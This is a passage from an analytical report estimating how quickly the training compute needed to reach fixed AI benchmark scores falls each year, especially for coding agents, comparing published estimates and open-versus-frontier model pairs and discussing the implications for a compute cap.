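The estimate for SWE-bench Verified looks similar to the others, but it is based on only 13 data points, so its interval is wide enough to include no fall or even a small rise. On GPQA Diamond, prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold a year for the lowest-scoring group.

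Prices also fall when chips get cheaper or companies accept lower profits. To remove the effect of profits, Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open models, since any hosting company can offer them and competition should keep margins thin. Among these models, prices fell 4.6-fold a year for science and 4.7-fold for mathematics. They then divided by 1.43 to account for cheaper hardware, which left a little over threefold. This correction may be slightly too large, because it assumes that hardware costs fall by 30 percent a year, whereas the title of the source they cite refers to a 30 percent rise in performance per dollar. Dividing by 1.3 instead would leave about 3.5-fold. There were too few open models to repeat the analysis for SWE-bench Verified.

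The result agrees closely with the threefold fall in pretraining compute, but this could be a coincidence. The cost of running a model depends on its active parameters and the number of tokens it generates, but not on the number of tokens it was trained on. Developers can therefore lower the price of reaching a given score by training smaller models for longer, without reducing the training compute needed to reach it.

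### Putting 38 benchmarks on one scale

Most benchmarks are useful for only a year or two before the best models approach full marks, which makes long trends hard to measure. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* by fitting a single scale to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They rated each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty on this scale, and assumed that a model's score rises along an S-shaped curve as its capability passes the benchmark's difficulty. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60, the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet 1.97 and GPT-5 2.65.

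They then related capability C to training compute F:

C = k × log F + b.

Here k is the capability gained from more compute with the same methods, and b stands for the quality of the methods and data. Meta's early Llama models allow an estimate of k, because each generation came in several sizes with the same training recipe. Three generations gave an average of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The yearly fall in the compute needed for a fixed capability is then

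exp(0.297 / 0.168) = 5.9,

or about sixfold.

The result depends heavily on k. A low k means that compute adds little capability, so better methods must explain more of the observed progress, and each unit of progress is worth more compute. Llama 2 implies a k of 0.20 and a fourfold yearly fall. Llama 3.1 implies a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold fall, and the researchers could not explain why it differs so much. Across the three generations and their error ranges, the yearly fall could be anywhere from 1-fold (no fall) to 50-fold. Estimating k from all models with known compute lowers the central figure to 2.7-fold. A regression of capability on compute and release date raises it to 20-fold, but compute and methods improved together, so the regression cannot easily separate their effects.

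A single scale of general capability also fits coding poorly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher on SWE-bench Verified than its general capability predicts, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. A general estimate of how fast required compute falls may therefore be wrong for coding agents, even if it is right on average.

In an appendix, Ho and colleagues also measured the fall in required compute directly. They grouped models into narrow bands of capability. In each band, they fitted a line to the earliest model with known training compute and each later model that used less compute than all those before it. The median fall across the ten bands was about 10-fold a year, but the bands ranged from 2-fold to 400-fold.

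Overlapping bands account for part of the spread. The two steepest falls, 400-fold and 300-fold, come from bands covering capabilities of 1.2 to 1.5 and 1.3 to 1.6, which must share many models. The three bands that include the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet's capability give falls of 10-fold, 20-fold and 40-fold. The two that include the capability of Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning (2.22) each give a 2-fold fall. Ho and colleagues had few models to work with and consider this method less reliable than their main one.

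### The line of least compute

On 24 December 2025, the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI, published a larger study of the same kind. Aaron Scher's *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60× per year* takes training compute from Epoch AI's database, with a few corrections, and measures capability by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, then an average of ten benchmarks. The main analysis uses only models whose compute figures Epoch AI labels "confident" or "likely".

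Scher picks a score on the index, such as 30, and lists every model that reaches it in order of release. Scher keeps the first model and each later one that took less compute to train than every model before it, then plots the logarithm of their training compute against release date and fits a straight line. The slope gives the yearly fall in compute at that score. A model that scores far above 30 is also included if it sets a record for low compute.

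Scher repeated this at every fifth point on the index. The last column below shows how much the result changes if you leave out any one record-setter and redraw the line.

| Index score | Models that reach it | Models on the line | Yearly fall | Yearly fall with one model left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80 | 7 | 16-fold | 9 to 22 |
| 10 | 67 | 3 | 70-fold | 1.2 to 10 million |
| 15 | 57 | 6 | 11-fold | 8 to 13 |
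| 20 | 51 | 8 | 9-fold | 8 to 33 |
| 25 | 39 | 7 | 210-fold | 50 to 320 |
| 30 | 31 | 5 | 17-fold | 14 to 26 |
| 35 | 30 | 5 | 26-fold | 21 to 9,500 |
| 40 | 22 | 6 | 16-fold | 9 to 17,000 |
| 45 | 15 | 6 | 30,000-fold | 3,300 to 210,000 |
| 50 | 10 | 2 | 2-fold | Too few models |
| 55 | 6 | 2 | 11-fold | Too few models |
| 60 | 3 | 2 | 6-fold | Too few models |

The median of the twelve rates is 16-fold a year. Scher also calculated a weighted average of the slopes, giving more weight to scores with better data and none to scores of 50 and above. This average is 57-fold a year, rounded to "60×" in the title.

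The two figures differ largely because of one row, the 30,000-fold yearly fall at a score of 45. That rate is extrapolated from a line that covers less than seven months, from February to September 2025, and drops about 300-fold in that time. Without that row, the weighted average drops from 57-fold to 25-fold. The median hardly depends on any one row, so it is the better summary.

As a check, Scher compared two of Alibaba's models. Qwen2.5-72B took about 8.6 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months later, outperformed it with 7.8 × 10^23. That 11-fold fall in training compute is equivalent to about 46-fold a year. But the newer model reasons before answering and generated about seven times as many tokens on the index, so running it uses up some of the compute saved in training.

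Several features of the method make the fall look steeper than it was. The line follows the lowest compute figures, so any model whose compute Epoch AI has underestimated is likely to end up on it. Scher's early versions gave rates such as 200-fold until he found errors in the figures for two small models. The lines for the lowest scores also start with too much compute. GPT-4, which scored 21.5, is the first model on the lines for 5, 10, 15 and 20 because the data has no usable entries for the weaker models that probably reached some of those scores earlier with less compute. Scher also used each reasoning model's score at its highest setting, which favors recent models because they are more likely to be reasoning models.

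### Grok 3 and Llama 3.1

A commenter on the post argued that two models drove the result. xAI's Grok 3 and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B are widely seen as having made up for inefficient methods with huge amounts of compute, so any competent successor looks like a large gain in efficiency by comparison. The commenter suggested reporting separate rates for catching up with models like these and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

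Grok 3 shows how the method can mislead. It starts the line at a score of 45, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with much less compute. The drop occurred because Anthropic was already more efficient, not because developers found a tenfold improvement in that week.

Scher reran the analysis without either model. The weighted average fell from 57-fold to 44-fold, and the median stayed at 16-fold. The commenter accepted that the original objection was wrong, but still thought it significant that the average had dropped so much, probably because of one influential model. Scher also pointed out that the lines at 30, 35 and 40 include neither model and still fall by 16-fold to 26-fold a year.

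The rerun still omits some models. OpenAI's o1 reached Grok 3's level earlier and may have used less compute, but there is no good public estimate of its training compute. Including o1 would make the starting point earlier and perhaps lower, and the slope gentler. The coding record has the same problem, because the compute used to train the first model to reach a score is usually the least certain figure.

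The commenter had other reasons to expect a lower true rate. Developers increasingly train for benchmarks, test questions leak into training data, and reasoning models move some of the compute from training to use. Scher replied that the cost of use matters little for catastrophic risks, since even an expensive task usually costs far less than a dangerous actor can afford. That is a fair point for a compute cap, because a cap on training does not limit what people spend on running a model. But training for benchmarks and leaked test questions still push the measured rate up.

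### Two forecasts for September 2026

After weighing the other literature, Scher judged that required compute was falling about 20-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 200-fold. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, released on 29 September 2025, had scored 65.9 on the index after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher used his estimate to predict the least compute that would be enough to score 65 exactly a year later, and the commenter replied with a competing prediction.

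| Forecaster | Least compute for a score of 65 | Implied fall in a year | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher | 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP | 20-fold | 1.9 × 10^22 to 1.9 × 10^24 |
| The commenter | 3 × 10^23 FLOP | 13-fold | 6 × 10^22 to 1 × 10^24 |

The date has passed, but no one seems to have published an assessment of the two forecasts, and making one now would be hard. Both refer to the index as it stood in December 2025, and Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its indices as they stop being useful, as Scher expected. If the tests have become harder, a score of 65 is now a stricter target than the forecasters intended. A fair assessment would need scores on the December 2025 version for models released up to September 2026, and a good compute figure for the smallest model that reached 65. Alibaba has not published exact token counts for its small mixture-of-experts models, which are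 likely candidates.

The forecasts were plausible, judging by the coding record. Qwen3-Coder-Next took an estimated 3.1 to 8.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train. If that model, or another trained with similar compute, would have scored 65 on the old index, the result would be inside both forecast intervals.

Even a clean result might not have settled much, because the two central forecasts differ by a factor of 1.6, while Epoch AI's "confident" compute estimates can be off by a factor of three. Scher's interval is also wide enough to include the older rate it was meant to replace. A threefold fall would have left the requirement at 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, inside Scher's range and just outside the commenter's. The exchange is more informative for where the two agreed. The commenter thought Scher's method was unreliable and would overstate the true rate, but still expected it to show a 13-fold fall over the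 next year.

### Epoch AI's best guess

In February 2026, an essay in Epoch AI's newsletter compared the published estimates and offered a best guess that required compute falls tenfold a year, with an 80 percent interval of 2-fold to 50-fold. These numbers are the author's personal judgement, and the author says they might change from day to day. The table lists the main estimates of training compute behind that guess, including one by Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) that uses a statistical model.

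| Estimate | Stage of training | Method | Yearly fall | Interval or range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | Pretraining | Mainly a statistical model | 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | Statistical model | 3-fold | 2 to 40 |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, main result | Mostly pretraining | Statistical model | 6-fold | 1 to 50 |
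| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025, appendix | Mostly pretraining | Line of least compute | 10-fold | 2 to 400 |
| Scher, 2025 | Mostly pretraining | Line of least compute | 16-fold (median) | 2 to 200, around a personal estimate of 20 |

The statistical models give lower rates than the lines of least compute. This may be partly because the models try to separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, while a line of least compute also reflects inefficient first attempts and errors in the data. The higher figures still matter for a compute cap, because if a legislature sets the cap after seeing an inefficient first model, developers will quickly get under it, whatever the reason.

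Some statistical models assume that the quality of methods depends only on the date, which treats all developers as equally good at any moment. The researcher Parker Whitfill argued that this assumption could make an estimate much too high or too low, and that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower than one model's estimate.

The essay's best guess is higher than most of the statistical results because it is meant to cover all training compute, including the stages after pretraining. There is little evidence on those stages. Anthropic's safety policy mentions a threefold yearly improvement in them, a figure it describes as informal and does not explain. Early reasoning models brought an estimated gain of about tenfold on some science and mathematics tests, but this happened once, so it can't be treated as a yearly rate.

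A direct comparison of two models gives a lower figure. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute as GPT-3 did in 2020 but scores much higher on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions. The essay estimates from the way MMLU scores rise with compute that the compute required for a given score falls 2-fold to 5-fold a year.

At tenfold a year, DeepSeek-V3's methods would also have to be about a million times more efficient than those of GPT-2, which came out almost six years earlier. According to the essay, this is hard to believe of the algorithms alone, and better training data and improvements that grow with scale explain much of it. Tenfold is therefore more defensible as a rate for the last few years than as a long-run constant.

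### Cheaper answers and falling loss in late 2026

Two findings from the autumn of 2026 also suggest rapid progress, but neither measures training compute. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, September 2026) found that the cost of reaching a given score had fallen 13-fold a year since 2023, or about 47 percent a quarter. The figure covers five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill, but none in programming.

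*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) concerns the cost of running a model, as does the study by Gundlach and colleagues. In one of its examples, an OpenAI reasoning model scored 75 percent on GPQA Diamond in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question, and GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score less than 18 months later for 0.04 cents. That 750-fold fall, or more than 80-fold a year, is far steeper than the average. Cheaper chips, lower profit margins and smaller models that took a great deal of compute to train all contribute to such falls.

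In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), measures progress in pretraining by how well the company's base models predict text they have not seen. Base models have had no training after pretraining. Researchers call the prediction error the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the data for the evaluation group METR in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. Their analysis covers 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's own projects. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

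Cotra and colleagues plot loss against release date, and a company can lower its loss by training with more compute, using better methods, or both. The seven-fold acceleration in loss therefore does not imply a seven-fold fall in required compute. Calculating how fast required compute falls would take a compute figure for each model and an estimate of how much of each drop in loss came from compute alone. The data also follows one company's progress at the frontier, so it does not show how soon a smaller training run could match an older model.

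The break in the trend may reflect OpenAI's timing more than the pace of research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a collection of posts on LessWrong, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that when it solved the problem in early 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research and a larger stock of chips at once. Catching up this way would produce the same sharp bend even if researchers kept finding improvements at the same rate. If this is right, the steep part of the curve should not last.

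Loss also leaves out much of what makes a coding agent good. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in December and pointed out that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn skills such as writing code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

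## The yearly rate for coding agents, worked out from the record

Few of the published estimates of how fast required compute falls involve programming. The coding record is thin, but it allows a separate calculation. If the first model to reach a score took C1 FLOP to train, and a later one reached the same score t years afterwards with C2 FLOP, the yearly rate is

r = (C1/C2)^(1/t).

Meta's CWM is the easiest case, because its compute is the best documented. It passed 49 percent on SWE-bench Verified in September 2025, 0.92 years after the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached that score. Epoch AI estimates 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP for the Sonnet model, and CWM took about 2.5 × 10^24, so

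r = (3.6 × 10^25 / 2.5 × 10^24)^(1/0.92) = 14.4^1.09 = 18.

The requirement fell about 14-fold, and at the same pace it would have fallen 18-fold over a full year.

### Rates at each score level

The table below applies the formula to the other matches. The central rate uses the best estimate of training compute for both models. The low rate assumes that the frontier model used a third of its estimated compute and that the open model used the most the evidence allows. The high rate assumes that the frontier model used three times its estimate and that the open model used the least the evidence allows. Epoch AI gives a margin of a factor of three for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. That margin is probably too narrow for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, whose estimates Epoch AI labels speculative.

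| Score | Frontier model | Later open model | Gap in years | Fall in compute | Yearly rate, central | Yearly rate, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | CWM, dense | 0.92 | 14-fold | 18-fold | 4 to 60 |
| 49% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | gpt-oss-20b, mixture of experts | 0.79 | 160-fold | 620-fold | 60 to 6,000 |
| 60% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | gpt-oss-120b, mixture of experts | 0.44 | 15-fold | 430-fold | 6 to 26,000 |
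| 70% | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3.5-27B, dense | 0.76 | 9-fold | 17-fold | 1.5 to 180 |
| 70% | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-Coder-Next, mixture of experts | 0.70 | 100-fold | 680-fold | 70 to 6,500 |
| 75% | GPT-5 | Qwen3.6-27B, dense | 0.71 | 11-fold | 31-fold | 2.4 to 400 |
| 77% | Claude Opus 4.5 or an earlier closed model | Qwen3.6-27B, dense | 0.4 or more | | | |

The three dense models give central rates of 17-fold to 31-fold a year. Their agreement is partly luck, given how wide the ranges are. The mixture-of-experts models give rates in the hundreds. The rates for gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Coder-Next are that high mainly because these models have only 3 to 4 billion active parameters.

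For gpt-oss-120b, the reason is that OpenAI released it on 5 August 2025, less than six months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Its score is also a doubtful match for Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, because it drops to just under 60 percent if the 23 tasks that OpenAI left out are counted as failures. If gpt-oss-120b is excluded, the next model in the record to pass Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score is Qwen3-Coder-Next, which gives a rate of about 87-fold over a gap of 0.94 years.

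The last row has no rate because nobody outside Anthropic has a usable compute figure for Claude Opus 4.5, which had passed 77 percent by November 2025. The closest substitute is the row for GPT-5, which scored 74.9 percent.

The choice of harness adds uncertainty that the low and high rates do not cover. CWM scores above 49 percent only with Meta's own tools. If we exclude it for that reason, the next dense model with a compute estimate is Qwen3.5-27B, from February 2026. The compute needed then falls 6-fold over 1.34 years, or about 4-fold a year instead of 18-fold.

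### What short gaps do to a rate

Mistral AI's updated Devstral Small passed 49 percent in July 2025, 0.72 years after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its token count is unpublished, but if it was 11 trillion, training took 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, and the compute requirement fell 23-fold. Raising 23 to the power of 1/0.72 gives a yearly rate of 78-fold. This rate is extrapolated from about nine months of decline, and nobody has observed a full year at that pace.

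Errors in the compute figures grow in the same way. If Devstral Small's token count was 36 trillion, the fall was only 7-fold and the yearly rate 15-fold, so a threefold difference in tokens makes a fivefold difference in the rate. A threefold error in either model's compute changes the rate 12-fold over a gap of 0.44 years, as with gpt-oss-120b, but only 1.7-fold over two years.

The estimated rate also depends on the time between the models' releases. Public tests may understate the lag of open models by about four months. Adding four months to the gap between Claude Sonnet 4 and Qwen3.5-27B, with the same compute figures, lowers the yearly rate from 17-fold to 7-fold.

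Yearly rates calculated from very short gaps are meaningless. Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B and gpt-oss-20b passed 49 percent within a week of each other in the summer of 2025, and gpt-oss-20b took about a third as much training compute. Annualised, that difference is a factor with more than 20 digits.

The rates in the hundreds also give compute figures that are too low when projected forward. At 620-fold a year, the compute needed for 49 percent would have dropped to 9 × 10^19 FLOP by October 2026. That is about a sixth of the compute used to train a 0.6-billion-parameter research model, one of the smallest models mentioned so far. No known coding agent comes close to 49 percent with so little training compute.

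### A one-off drop and a continuing decline

Part of each measured fall comes from comparing a general frontier model with a later, small model built mainly for code. A developer who cares mostly about programming can skip some of the training a general assistant needs, but this reduces compute only once. The rest of the fall comes from methods and data that keep improving.

Suppose the one-off step divides the required compute by K and the continuing decline divides it by s every year. Then

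C1/C2 = K × s^t, so r = K^(1/t) × s.

With a one-off step of K = 3, the calculated yearly rate is nine times the continuing decline if the gap is six months, three times if it is one year, and 1.7 times if it is two years. In the Devstral example, a one-off step of 3 would leave a continuing decline of 17-fold a year, and one of 10 would leave 3-fold a year.

Nobody has measured K directly. The best evidence comes from models with similar scores that were released at about the same time, since methods had no time to improve between the releases.

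| Models | Time apart | Scores on SWE-bench Verified | Ratio of estimated compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 | Same day | 72.5% and 72.7% | 3 |
| gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, high setting | Same day | 62.4% and 60.7% | 5 to 20 |
| Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3-Coder-Next | Three weeks | 72.4% and about 71% | 11 |

Anthropic apparently used three times as much compute to train Opus 4 as Sonnet 4 without any benefit on this test, although Epoch AI's figures for both models are speculative. The two Qwen models suggest that choosing a mixture of experts over a dense model can cut training compute about tenfold. Developers can make both savings as soon as a model first reaches a score, so neither belongs in a yearly rate that is meant to continue.

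The falls are also similar in size, which is another sign of a one-off step. Leaving aside gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Coder-Next, they range from 9-fold to 15-fold, and the longest gap does not go with the largest fall. If compute had declined steadily at 18-fold a year, it would have fallen less than 4-fold in the 0.44 years before gpt-oss-120b and 14-fold in the 0.92 years before CWM. The estimates are too rough to test this properly, but the similarity could simply reflect developers' compute budgets. By Epoch AI's estimates, training the closed models took between 3 and 7 × 10^25 FLOP, while developers of open models had about a tenth of that. The ratio mainly reflects how much compute each group chose to use, and the new information in each match is how many months it took.

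For example, with K = 3, the continuing decline is 5.5-fold a year for CWM, 4-fold for Qwen3.5-27B and 6.6-fold for Qwen3.6-27B. These rates are about a quarter of the uncorrected ones.

### The decline among small open models alone

Comparing small open models only with each other avoids most of the one-off step, because they were all built on limited budgets. It also avoids the guesses about closed models. Its weakness is that the record covers less than two years.

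In December 2024, the SWE-Gym project's agent reached 20.6 percent with a base model trained with 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP. CWM passed that score nine months later with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, a 1.8-fold fall in compute, or 2.2-fold a year. The SWE-smith project's agent used the same base model as SWE-Gym's to reach 40.2 percent in April 2025, only five months before CWM, so the same 1.8-fold fall comes to about 4-fold a year. Both rates are probably too low, because CWM scored 53.9 percent, and a model that only had to reach 20 or 40 percent could have been trained with less compute.

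The fall is steeper when mixture-of-experts models are included. The least training compute in the record for a score of 20 percent is 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP, for gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, which is 20 times less than SWE-Gym's agent needed. Spread over the nearly two years from December 2024 to December 2026, this is a fall of about 5-fold a year. The whole fall had happened by August 2025, and none of the later models described so far took less compute than gpt-oss-20b.

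Developers raised scores by using better methods, while keeping their training runs about the same size. Dense models of around 30 billion parameters went from 20.6 percent in December 2024 to 77.2 percent in April 2026, a gain of about 3.5 points a month. Central estimates of their training compute stayed between 2.5 × 10^24 and 7 × 10^24 FLOP. The small mixture-of-experts models show the same pattern. Qwen3-Coder-Next scored about 10 points higher than gpt-oss-20b with similar or somewhat more compute.

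A rise in score at constant compute weakens a cap, but it can't be reliably converted into a yearly fall in compute. The conversion requires knowing how many points a developer gains by using ten times the compute with the same methods. The two gpt-oss models come closest to a test of this. The one trained with more compute scores 10.5 points higher at the low reasoning setting, slightly lower at the medium setting, and 1.7 points higher at the high setting. These differences vary so much that the 57-point rise of the dense models could correspond to almost any reduction in compute.

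### A cross-check with METR's time horizons

METR's method of measuring coding agents avoids some of the problems with SWE-bench Verified. Its tasks are mostly private and cover software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their times on successful attempts. It then runs an agent several times on each task and fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time a person needs. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50 percent.

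In June 2025, METR published time horizons for six open models from DeepSeek and Alibaba, after running each eight times on 131 of its longer tasks. It found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models were about as capable as frontier models from late 2024. METR added gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2 Thinking later in the year. The table pairs open models with closed models that have similar horizons.

| Closed model | Horizon in minutes (interval) | Open model | Horizon in minutes (interval) | Gap in years | Fall in compute | Yearly rate |
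|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | Qwen2.5-72B, September 2024 | 5.2 (2.2 to 10.8) | 1.52 | 2.4-fold | 1.8-fold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, June 2024 | 18.2 (9.3 to 35.0) | DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 18.5 (8.8 to 34.7) | 0.52 | 11-fold | 96-fold |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), October 2024 | 29.0 (13.0 to 58.4) | DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 31.2 (13.0 to 63.9) | 0.60 | 11-fold | 52-fold |
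| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded), October 2024 | 29.0 (13.0 to 58.4) | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 45 | 0.79 | 16-fold | 33-fold |
| o1, December 2024 | 39.2 (17.8 to 82.2) | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 45 | 0.67 | | |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 54.2 (27.9 to 89.0) | Kimi K2 Thinking, November 2025 | 58 | 0.70 | At least 6-fold | At least 12-fold |

The compute figures are again rough. According to Epoch AI, DeepSeek-V3 took about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, and the table uses the same number for R1-0528, which is V3 with further training. For Kimi K2 Thinking, the table uses Epoch AI's estimate of 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the newer Kimi K2.5, and this figure is probably too high. The DeepSeek and Kimi models are small only in training compute, since they have hundreds of billions of parameters.

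OpenAI's o1 has no public compute estimate, so its row has no rate. Gpt-oss-120b came out eight months after o1 and had a slightly longer horizon, but a shorter one than Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On SWE-bench Verified, gpt-oss-120b and Claude 3.7 Sonnet have almost the same score if you ignore the 23 tasks OpenAI left out. The private tasks therefore support the 49 percent match better than the 60 percent one.

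GPT-4 and Qwen2.5-72B have by far the longest gap between releases and give by far the lowest rate. That rate looks too low. METR could not run Qwen2.5-72B reliably with a larger token budget, and thought it was the only one of the six models that might have benefited from one. DeepSeek-V3 came out three months later with less than half of Qwen2.5-72B's compute and more than three times its horizon. From GPT-4 to DeepSeek-V3, the compute needed fell 6-fold over 1.79 years, or 2.8-fold a year. That rate is still a minimum, because DeepSeek-V3 far surpassed GPT-4.

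The match between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 is much less exact than it looks from their horizons of 18.2 and 18.5 minutes. At the bottom of its interval, DeepSeek-V3 would have a horizon of 8.8 minutes, about the same as the 8.6 that METR measured for the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. The fall would then be 6.5-fold over 1.14 years, or about 5-fold a year. At the top of its interval, DeepSeek-V3 would be ahead of the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released only two months earlier, and the formula would give a rate of more than half a million-fold a year. The real uncertainty is smaller, because the intervals allow for a completely different selection of tasks, while METR tested these models on largely the same ones. An easy selection would therefore have raised both horizons.

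METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, a revision from January 2026, shows how much measured horizons depend on the choice of tasks. METR enlarged its set from 170 to 228 tasks and moved to different testing software. GPT-4's horizon fell from 5.4 to 3.5 minutes and the horizon of its November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6, while GPT-5's rose from 138 to 214. The software change alone lowered GPT-4o's horizon on the original tasks from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes. METR did not retest the open models, so only the older Time Horizon results allow comparisons between open and closed models.

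METR's procedure may also put open models at a disadvantage. METR spent about one working day per model on getting the DeepSeek and Qwen models to perform well, less than it had spent on some earlier models. It also runs open models through outside hosting companies, which can slightly reduce their performance. Both would make open models appear to reach a given score later than they really did, and make the yearly rate look lower.

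However, some of the open models compare less well when METR calculates the task length at which an agent succeeds 80 percent of the time instead of 50 percent. R1-0528 manages 3.8 minutes against 4.6 for the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Kimi K2 Thinking manages 12 minutes against 15 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so neither had quite caught up in reliability. DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss-120b stay ahead of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet versions they are paired with.

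Few newer measurements of open models exist. METR added eight closed models and no open ones to its public list between late November 2025 and May 2026, so the list can't be used to check the 2026 Qwen models. In its January revision, METR estimated that the best horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. At those rates, an open model with half the horizon of the best closed model is about three to four months behind.

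Epoch AI has tested newer open models, but its index measures general ability. Qwen 3.6 Flash scored 145.2 in April 2026, practically the same as its predecessor's 144.9 in February. Between the same two generations, Alibaba's 27-billion-parameter model gained about 5 points on SWE-bench Verified. This is weak evidence that small models are improving faster at programming than in general, because the Flash models are different from the 27-billion-parameter ones and the index is uncertain by several points.

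### A central range for coding agents

Measuring over a longer period reduces the distortion from short gaps. For each score, the next table takes the least compute in the record and spreads the fall over the whole period from the first crossing to 5 December 2026, instead of stopping at the first match. Developers could have reached the score with even less compute at any point in that period, but no model in the record did.

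| Score | First model | Least compute in the record | Fall in compute | Years to December 2026 | Yearly rate, central | Yearly rate, low to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | gpt-oss-20b, 2.3 × 10^23 | 160-fold | 2.12 | 11-fold | 5 to 25 |
| 62% | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Qwen3-Coder-Next, 5.1 × 10^23 | 67-fold | 1.78 | 11-fold | 4 to 26 |
| 70% | Claude Sonnet 4 | Qwen3-Coder-Next, 5.1 × 10^23 | 100-fold | 1.54 | 20-fold | 7 to 55 |

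These rates still include the one-off savings, but spread over a longer period. They could be too low if someone has trained a smaller model that passes these scores without publishing its compute, or too high because the token counts for both open models are uncertain and the figures mainly cover pretraining.

For coding agents, a reasonable central range is that the training compute needed for a given score falls 5-fold to 30-fold a year over the first two years after the score is first reached, with a middle value of about 12-fold. The middle value is close to the long-gap rates for scores of 49 and 62 percent. The 30-fold rate is about the highest from the dense models. The 5-fold rate is about what remains of the dense models' rates after removing a one-off threefold step, and it matches the fall among small open models since December 2024. The range includes Epoch AI's general guess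 of 10-fold and the median of 16-fold from Scher's line of least compute. The threefold rate from studies of pretraining is below the range.

For periods longer than two years, the lower half of the range is more likely, because the one-off savings are spread over more years. The comparisons among small open models and between GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3 suggest a continuing decline of about 2-fold to 5-fold a year. The fall in the first year can be much larger than 30-fold, as when gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3-Coder-Next cut the known requirement by 100-fold or more in about nine months.

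The result depends most on the estimate of the frontier model's training compute. At 70 percent, the plausible token counts for Qwen3-Coder-Next only move the long-gap rate between 14-fold and 27-fold. Epoch AI labels its compute estimate for Claude Sonnet 4 "speculative", which nominally allows an error of 31-fold in either direction, so the same rate could be anywhere from 2-fold to 180-fold. Anthropic's statements about cost make such extreme errors unlikely for its earlier Sonnet models, so the rates at 49 and 62 percent deserve more weight than the one at 70.

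## Compute the count leaves out, and whether the fall would continue under a cap

The training-compute figures for small open models cover little besides pretraining and leave out other computation that helped produce the scores. Most of the omitted items are small, but training the teacher, the stronger model whose outputs a small model learns from, can take many times as much compute as training the small model.

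### How large the missing items are

| Compute left out | Example | Estimated FLOP | Compared with the small model's counted training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the teacher | Qwen3-Coder-480B-A35B, teacher of Qwen3-Coder-Next | 7.6 × 10^24 | 15 times |
| Generating synthetic data | Rewriting a trillion tokens of web pages for Qwen3-Coder-Next | 1.4 × 10^23 | 27% |
| Reinforcement learning | DeepSWE-Preview | At most 3.3 × 10^22 | 0.5% |
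| Reinforcement learning | CWM, first stage | About 3 × 10^22 | 1% |
| Failed runs | DeepSWE-Preview's abandoned trial | At most 1.7 × 10^22 | 0.2% |
| Reasoning in use | Qwen3-Coder-Next on one SWE-rebench problem | 5 × 10^16 | A ten-millionth |

The table uses the middle estimate of 5.1 × 10^23 FLOP for Qwen3-Coder-Next and assumes that Alibaba trained the teacher on 36 trillion tokens.

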